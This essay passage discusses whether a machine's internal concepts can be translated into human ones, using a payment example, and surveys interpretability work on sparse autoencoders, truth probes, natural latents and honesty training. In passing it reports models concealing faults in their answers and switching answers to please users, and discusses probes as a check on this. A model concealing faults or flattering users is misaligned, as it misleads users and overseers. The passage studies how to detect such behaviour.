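Machines may also divide a concept that people had always treated as one. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this model splintering. Features that always occurred together in an old model can occur separately in a finer one, so it is no longer clear how the old concept applies.

Suppose each of the machine's ten types splits into two, and the examples behind each of the six labels all came from one half. Six of the new types are then labelled and fourteen are not, so the number of possible completions rises from 16 to 2<sup>14</sup>, or 16,384. Some splits will be harmless, such as dividing banknotes by the direction of their fibres. But if notes divide into genuine ones and forgeries, the halves need different labels. And if "accepted by Bo" divides into acceptance by Bo himself and acceptance by his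 bookkeeping program, the half that involves the program may have no correct label.

In Armstrong's remedy, concept extrapolation, the machine keeps several ways of extending the concept and asks people about cases where those ways give different answers. This can save a lot of labelling. In the table, only the forgeries distinguish the functional test from the onlooker's rule, so the machine needs to ask about just one type. But it has to ask someone who knows the notes are forged.

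### The cases that the problem leaves out

The map c as described so far gives every machine state a definite human counterpart, but unsettled cases don't have one. Christiano and colleagues set these cases aside and focused on what they called the narrow version of the problem, which covers straightforward questions with unambiguous answers. In this version, a training method fails only if the machine gives a clearly wrong answer and is in a position to know that the answer is wrong.

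A difference in ontology does not by itself make a case ambiguous. One of their examples is a machine that describes the world as constantly changing fields and has no notion of a chair that lasts through time. If nobody has touched a chair and someone asks whether it is the one they were sitting on a minute ago, the machine should still answer "yes". If someone secretly swapped the chair for an identical one, the machine would clearly be wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

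Their treatment of miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease, is closer to the problem of realizers. Suppose that ten guests fall ill after a party, and their doctors can explain such an outbreak only by miasma. The machine knows that a virus was the cause. Christiano and colleagues thought the machine should ideally say that miasma was present, since something real produces the pattern that people use the word to explain. But if a poisoner had picked the victims from the guest list, "miasma" would be the wrong answer, even though the same ten people were ill. They did not count this as a clear test of a training method, because the human concept is too poor to settle what the machine should say.

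They also left out questions such as whether an object that an AI has assembled atom by atom is really a strawberry. But they thought the machine should be able to say that the object didn't come from a strawberry plant, and if anyone doubted whether the plant was a real one, the machine could trace the object's history further back.

They had two reasons for thinking that narrow answers might be enough to use a powerful AI safely. First, the most important questions are whether people are alive, well and able to think for themselves, and if these become hard to answer, something has already gone wrong. Second, people who are safe can leave the difficult questions about what they value to their later and wiser selves. So the machine would not have to explain every event beyond human understanding, as long as it didn't give a false account of why people appear to be safe.

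This may be a good reason not to demand more from a first solution, but it doesn't show that narrow answers are enough for Ann and Bo. New means of payment often raise unsettled questions even when nothing has gone wrong, and someone still has to decide whether Ann owes twenty dollars.

### Probabilities and confessions

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a type of system called Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. The system is meant to explain what people say and do rather than to imitate or please them.

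With only the six labels in the table, such a system could report a probability of one half that the concert ticket counts as payment, which is more honest than guessing. If its only hypotheses were the functional test and the onlooker's rule, with equal probability, its answer about the ticket would be nearly certain, and it would give the forgeries a probability of one half. Ann could then see which case needed a better label.

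The probabilities depend on what the system assigned to each rule before it had any data. A common method halves the probability of a theory for each extra bit, or binary digit, in its description. If the functional test took ten bits more to describe than the onlooker's rule, it would start out 1,024 times less likely, and it would stay that way because both rules fit the labels. The system would then give a probability of about 0.999 that forged notes count as payment. Probabilities therefore don't remove the problem of the shorter rule, though they can show the uncertainty when the rules are similar in length. They could also mislead in unsettled cases, where "50 per cent" would suggest a fact still to be found.

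In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a separate report on whether it had kept to its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, so admitting a fault did not reduce the reward for the original answer. The reports often revealed faults that the original answers had concealed, and training made the reports modestly more honest.

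This removes one motive for a false report, but whoever assigns the reward still has to recognise an honest report. A judge that believed the forged notes were genuine would reward the model for reporting that Ann had paid. The confessions also concerned the model's own conduct, whereas Ann's question is about her debt. To answer her, the machine would still need a way to find payments among its own categories.

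## Whether human concepts have one counterpart inside neural networks

Researchers can record every number that a neural network computes, so they can look directly for a feature that represents payment. If one feature became active whenever somebody had paid a debt, by whatever means, a translator could simply read that feature.

Such a search shows how a network encodes a concept, but only indirectly how fine-grained the network's categories are. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, the internal signal, from its *content*, what the signal stands for.

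Most of the evidence also comes from language models, which learn to predict the next word of human writing. That writing usually refers to different payments by a common name, whereas the machine in the example tracks shells and electric charges. A single payment feature in a language model would therefore be weak evidence that the machine had one too.

### Taking a network's activity apart

A language model processes text in stages called layers. At each layer, its activity is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A single number in the list often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for concepts in *directions*, which are patterns across the whole list. They suppose that the activity is roughly a weighted sum of a few directions:

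- x ≈ z<sub>1</sub>a<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>a<sub>2</sub> + … + z<sub>m</sub>a<sub>m</sub>

Here x is the activity, each a is a direction, and each z is the strength of the matching feature. On any given text, nearly all the strengths are zero. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns the directions from many examples. One half computes the strengths from x, and the other half weights each direction by its strength and adds the results. Training reduces the difference between this sum and x while keeping most strengths at zero. Researchers choose the number of features, m, and influence how many can be active at once. They then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what it stands for.

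A single feature can respond to very different inputs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses one that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and it was most active only for that bridge. When the researchers set its activity to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. So the feature affected the model's output and didn't just accompany mentions of the bridge.

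Another feature in the same model responded to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes. Beckmann and Queloz call this concept "transit infrastructure". Its instances share a function but are about as unlike one another as shells and cheques, so a network can have a single feature for something close to a functional concept. But this network received words and pictures, and people write about ferries and tunnels in similar ways. A network that received only physical measurements might not group them.

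### When one feature becomes several

In 2023 Anthropic's researchers used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE trained on the same network, three features replaced it, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text, which is an example of *feature splitting*. The network had not changed, so the number of features depended at least partly on the SAE.

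David Chanin and colleagues described a related problem, *feature absorption*, in 2024. An SAE may have a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" but stays inactive on a few words that start with S, because a more specific feature for each of those words represents the first letter instead. A payment feature with gaps like this would miss some payments, and a researcher couldn't work out which ones from the concept of payment.

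In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a *canonical* set of features, one that is unique and complete and whose features don't break down into simpler ones. They trained eight SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They also used two existing SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

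First they moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If the smaller SAE reproduced the network's activity better with the new feature, that feature had supplied something it lacked. In an SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in the SAE with 768, and adding such features tended to improve the smaller SAE. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE was therefore missing some features, as well as being coarser.

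Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the directions that a large SAE had learned. It broke the feature for Albert Einstein into simpler ones for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check such results, they gave another language model descriptions of a feature's parts and asked which of five features the parts came from. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the parts explained only about 55 per cent of the variation in the large SAE's directions.

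This suggests that larger SAEs can join concepts as well as split them. Suppose a network encodes pictures that each show one of three shapes in one of three colours. A small SAE may learn six features and use two for each picture, such as "blue" and "square". A larger one may learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", because it can then describe each picture with a single feature. Leask and colleagues concluded that researchers should choose the size that suits their task. They acknowledged studying only two language models and no very large SAEs.

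### Do the general features come back?

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that a fixed set of features can exist even though SAEs of different sizes learn different features. They explain feature splitting using the example of pets, dogs and cats, and the explanation applies equally well to payments.

Suppose a network has one direction for payment in general, one for cash and one for bank transfers, and every payment in the training texts is of one type or the other. What the SAE learns depends on how many features it can spend on payments:

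| Features available | What the SAE learns | Is any feature active for all payments? |
|---|---|---|
| One | A blend, mostly the general direction | Yes |
| Two | "Payment in cash" and "payment by transfer" | No |
| Three | "Payment", "cash" and "transfer" | Yes |

A researcher who used only the middle SAE would report that the network had two unrelated features for payment. This would be false, because both features contain the general direction.

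Peng and colleagues found this pattern with words that begin with "a". They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers. In one model, the best "a" feature in the smallest SAE caught 96 per cent of the words beginning with "ab". With 2,048 features, the figure fell to 24 per cent, and with 131,072 it rose back to 95 per cent. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many features at once as the largest. Splitting may therefore come mainly from too tight a limit on active features.

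They also found that about 70 per cent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE. When they trained SAEs on different collections of text, between 26 and 59 per cent of the directions matched. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which the data vary most, at most 15 per cent matched in the same comparison, and typically about 1 per cent.

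These results weaken the conclusion that Leask and colleagues drew, but don't overturn it. Almost a third of the directions did not persist, and the tests covered embedding models, not the internal layers of a model that writes text. Two SAEs can also learn the same feature because they share a bias. If both are biased towards a single "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and "square" features, finding "blue square" twice does not show that the network uses it.

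### What would make the set unique?

Peng and colleagues back their experiments with a theorem. If a network's activity is a sum of a few directions at a time, the directions are distinct enough, and the inputs cover all the combinations, then no other set of directions can describe all the activity exactly with fewer features per input. Any smaller set must use at least twice as many features for some inputs. The original set is therefore unique among efficient descriptions. The theorem cannot show that a network meets these assumptions, and Peng and colleagues remark that someone might take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the assumptions.

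Without some assumptions, data on a network's activity cannot settle whether a concept has one counterpart inside it. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a small example, to which I have added payments and gifts. A network has two patterns of activity, u and v, and each occurs half the time. The network could be representing a payment three quarters of the time and a gift otherwise. If payments produce u two thirds of the time and v one third, and gifts always produce v, then u occurs with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, as observed. The same frequencies would result if the network had one concept that always produces u and another that always produces v, each occurring half the time.

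Both accounts predict exactly the same activity, so an observer who watches only u and v can never tell from their frequencies which account is right. On the first account, payment has two internal realizers, and an observer who sees v should think a payment as likely as a gift. On the second, each pattern has a single meaning. Squires and Ravikumar use the example to show that a method for extracting concepts needs explicit assumptions about how concepts produce activity. An experimenter could also look for other evidence, for instance by changing u to v and seeing what the network does next.

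Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that even a fixed set of directions may not determine which features are active. Suppose three directions in a plane point east, north and north-east. A point to the north-east can be described exactly as either "some east and some north" or "some north-east", so two SAEs could learn the same three directions and still represent that point with different active features.

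Nelson and colleagues give conditions under which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds a nearly unique set of features. The SAE must reproduce the activity well and have enough examples, features that occur together must have sufficiently distinct directions, and features must occur in varied combinations. Payment may fail the last condition, because if every payment in the training texts comes with a receipt, no method that relies on patterns of activity alone can separate a payment feature from a receipt feature. Nelson and colleagues also designed SAEs that meet these conditions better and reported more stable features, but a stable feature need not match a human concept.

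Researchers can measure stability by training the same SAE several times from different random starting points, but their results vary widely. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature had about a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another run. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) used the same similarity threshold on other SAEs and found unique matches for only 1.1 to 3.9 per cent of features. Part of the gap may come from how the two studies counted matches. But Gerasimov and colleagues got almost the same matches when they switched to a one-to-one rule, so differences between the models or the training probably matter too.

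The average was 75 per cent, but many features came back in nearly every run, a smaller group came back in almost none, and few were in between. The unstable ones mostly responded to fragments of words, punctuation and capital letters, and removing them did little harm to the network's predictions. The unstable features' individual directions changed from run to run, but together they filled much the same region of the space.

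A concept could therefore have a stable place in a network without having a stable feature. Williams and colleagues go further and question whether researchers should expect one true way to divide a network. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level of the body. This view seems right for many purposes, but a translator needs more than a useful description. If one division gives the network a payment feature and another doesn't, researchers building the translator need to know whether either feature set tracks payments correctly, which they can't learn by counting features.

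### A direction for truth

A different method starts from the human concept. Researchers label a set of statements as true or false, record the network's activity on each, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activity. If a weighted sum of the activity is enough to predict the label, they say the network has a *truth direction*. This would help greatly in building the direct translator. A user could give the network the sentence "Ann has paid Bo" and read from its activity whether it represents the sentence as true, without having to find where it represents payments.

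In 2023 Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes of this type and found that those trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Four statements show how this can happen:

| Statement | Is it true? | Is the city in the country named? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan. | No | No |
| Paris is not in France. | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Japan. | Yes | No |

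The last two columns agree on the affirmative statements and disagree on both negated ones. A probe that learned to check whether the city is in the country would do perfectly in training and then get every negated statement wrong. As with Kim's green samples of jadeite, success on one group gives no reason to expect success on the other.

In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed a fix. They found two directions in a language model's activity. One separates true statements from false ones, but its sign flips between affirmative and negated statements, like the last column of the table. The other separates them in the same way for both. A probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes the two directions, while one trained on both types can isolate the second.

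*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether the original failure depended on the language model rather than the probes, using Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It counted a probe as generalizing if the probe did better than chance on negated statements, so a probe could meet this standard and still misclassify many of them.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the result also depends on the layer of the network. They trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfectly reversed. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" scored almost 1 on new statements of the same type. On negated statements,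 the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0. Probes from the middle layers worked on both types of statement.

At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33 per cent, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more than the other. The split into two directions therefore seems to be specific to one stage of the model's processing. Early on, the model has linked Paris with France but has not yet combined this with the word "not".

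The same study included harder statements, such as sums with several steps or claims about how many of five cities are in Germany. A truth direction for these statements appeared later in the network and stabilized less clearly across layers. Most statements that people need a machine to check are more complex than a claim about where Paris is. To judge "Ann has paid Bo", the model may have to combine facts about a loan, a cheque and a bank's refusal, which would make the statement more like the claims about five cities.

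In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied five types of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within stories, and ethical judgements. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four. This is impressive because "A triangle has three sides" and "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" have little in common except that both are true in the relevant sense.

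But the same probes scored about 0.55, little better than chance, when the model gave a wrong answer to please a user. In these cases the model had first answered a science question one way, then changed its answer after reading that the user was an expert who believed something else. When the researchers trained a single probe on all the types of statement together, it did well on all of them. So a general direction existed, but training on narrower sets had not isolated it.

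The probes also did badly when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what the user expected and counted as a lie. This low score is harder to interpret because the researchers had reversed the labels. A direction that followed only the statement's truth should have ranked these cases backwards and scored near 0. A score near chance suggests that the direction followed neither truth nor the user's expectations consistently.

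Ying and colleagues then removed the general directions from the activity and trained new probes on what was left. These probes still worked on the type of truth they were trained on, but their accuracy fell towards chance on the other types. The network therefore had both a shared representation of truth and several specific to particular types, which is neither a single counterpart nor a mere disjunction.

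A network could contain either type of direction without using it. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers must be careful about what they infer from the presence of information in a network. When Ying and colleagues pushed the activity along a direction specific to one type of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers, but pushing it along the general direction made the answers slightly worse. The network may not rely on the general direction, even though an outside observer can compute it, as one can compute the average height of a crowd.

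Training a model to be a helpful assistant also changed the result. Probes trained on other types of truth scored 0.74 on answers meant to please the user in the original 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.62 after that training. An honest translator matters most for these answers, because what the user wants to hear differs from what the model would otherwise answer. If someone had checked a probe on the original model, the same probe would have been less reliable after the training.

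### Two ways to add on a clock

Different networks sometimes appear to do the same job in different ways. The best-known example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 8 + 7 makes 3 on a twelve-hour dial. Small networks can learn this kind of addition, usually on dials with more hours, and researchers can work out in detail how they do it.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, describes two methods that neural networks use for modular addition. Both place the numbers around a circle. On a twelve-hour dial, 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. The clock method adds the angles to get 450 degrees, which is the same position as 90 degrees, or 3. The pizza method averages the two points, which gives a point in the direction of 225 degrees, and doubling that angle also gives 90. For 1 + 2, the average lies in the opposite direction,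 at 45 degrees, which also doubles to 90.

Unlike the clock method, the pizza method breaks down for numbers on opposite sides of the dial, such as 1 and 7, because their average is at the centre and has no direction. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles, with the numbers spaced differently on each, so two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. Researchers can still measure the weakness, because the strength of a pizza network's answer on each circle depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several methods side by side. They seemed to have found a case of multiple realization in which anyone could inspect every part.

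In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues proposed that all these networks carry out one abstract procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact version identifies a number from several clues, which are its remainders. For example, if an hour between 0 and 11 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, it must be 11. In a network, each group of neurons provides a rougher clue by responding to numbers that are close together on one of the network's circles, and later layers combine the clues. Clock and pizza networks compute each clue differently but follow the same overall procedure.

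The single description above predicts that the number of circles a network needs will grow only with the logarithm of the number of hours, so a dial many times larger needs only a few more circles. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for deeper networks. A vague enough description, such as "they add numbers on a dial", will always fit all the networks, but it does not make this prediction. The more specific description therefore passes a test that Bechtel and Mundale's critics could reasonably set, which is that a coarser description should make new predictions.

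This case shows that a list of unlike mechanisms may reflect the level at which researchers have so far described them, so a failure to find one counterpart is weak evidence that there is none. It does not show that every disjunction will turn out to be a single kind on closer study. The networks all solved the same exact problem, whose known mathematical structure limits how it can be solved, and nothing similar limits what people may accept in payment. The difference between clocks and pizzas also remains real. A program that reads the answer from the angles inside a clock network could fail on a pizza network, even though one abstract description fits both.

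### Why networks might agree with one another

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that as networks grow and learn more tasks, fewer ways of representing the world will serve all those tasks, so different networks should move towards the same one. As evidence, they reported that language models and image models place the same things near each other, and that better language models agreed more closely with the image models.

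Huh and colleagues measured this by comparing each item's nearest neighbours in two networks. A score of 1 means all the neighbours are the same. The best score between language and image models was about 0.16. With ten neighbours for each item, that would mean fewer than two were the same on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score was high or low.

Some of the apparent agreement between networks may come from how it is measured. Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued in 2026 that common measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores even when the networks have no more in common. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores that shuffled data would produce. The rise in overall structural similarity with network size then largely disappeared, but the agreement about which items are close together remained.

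Peng and colleagues compared individual features in their two embedding models. Of the 131,072 features in each model, about 11,000 (8 per cent) matched closely, and about 27,000 (21 per cent) matched under a looser standard. The shared features included ones for trade tariffs, mechanical bearings and species of milkvetch. Peng and colleagues suggest that any system that describes things with a few features at a time faces pressure towards the same concepts. A simpler explanation is that both models learned from human writing, which already sorts the world into such topics. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that a machine trained without human writing would sort the world the same way.

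### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell ask when one observer's concepts must be definable in terms of another's. They imagine two observers who predict the same observations but explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. A latent could be the bias of a coin, which nobody sees directly but which explains the results of the tosses.

Their answer uses two conditions. Suppose that both observers watch two parts of the world, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>:

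- *Mediation*: given the latent, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> carry no further information about each other.
- *Redundancy*: someone could work out the latent from X<sub>1</sub> alone, and also from X<sub>2</sub> alone.

The bias of a coin comes close to meeting both conditions if X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are two long series of tosses of that coin. Someone can work out the bias almost exactly from either series, and once they know it, the first series doesn't help them predict the second.

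Let M be a machine latent that satisfies mediation, and H a human latent that satisfies redundancy. Then H must be a function of M. Once M is fixed, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are independent, but each of them determines H. If H could still vary, X<sub>1</sub> would carry information about X<sub>2</sub> through H, which contradicts their independence. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result still holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately true.

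Whether Ann has paid might satisfy redundancy, because Ann's records (X<sub>1</sub>) and Bo's records (X<sub>2</sub>) might each show whether the debt still exists. If they do, and the machine has a latent that explains everything the two sets of records have in common, then that latent determines whether Ann has paid, even if the machine has no category for payment.

The conditions fail in some of the hardest cases. If Ann hands over perfect forgeries, both sets of records show a payment that never happened, so nobody can work out the truth from either set. Bo's broken phone and the electricity credit that only his program knows about cause similar problems. The conditions also require the two observers to make the same predictions, but the machine was supposed to predict better than people do.

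Even where the conditions hold, the theorem shows only that a function from the machine's latent to the human one exists, not that the function is short or easy to learn. The translation map for payment is also a function, but its "yes" answers may come from an open-ended list of dissimilar states. The theorem does rule out that two machine states which people must distinguish look the same in M.

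### Concepts for which people have no words

Researchers looking for one counterpart usually start from a human word. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that this starting point is too narrow, because machines and people have different concepts. If a machine's category cuts across ours, any existing word for it will be wrong in some cases. They proposed inventing new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and human concepts that people want to teach machines.

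As a demonstration, researchers added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent it. One word let users control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. The method works, but both examples are concepts that people already had and could describe in a few ordinary words. They are better evidence that people can teach a machine a word than that machines have concepts we lack.

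Chess offers better evidence for the second claim. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted patterns from AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. They chose patterns that did not appear in the games of strong human players and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. Afterwards, the grandmasters were better at finding the program's moves in new positions of the same type. So people can learn at least some machine concepts, though this may not hold for people who are not among the world's best in a field, or for fields that lack the fixed rules and definite results of chess.

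A new word would help Ann if, for example, the machine had detected that a certain mixed group of transfers tends to arrive late, because she could learn to recognise and avoid that group. But to find out whether she has paid Bo, she would still need either the old word or a new word for every type of event that can settle a debt, and nobody can list all of those types.
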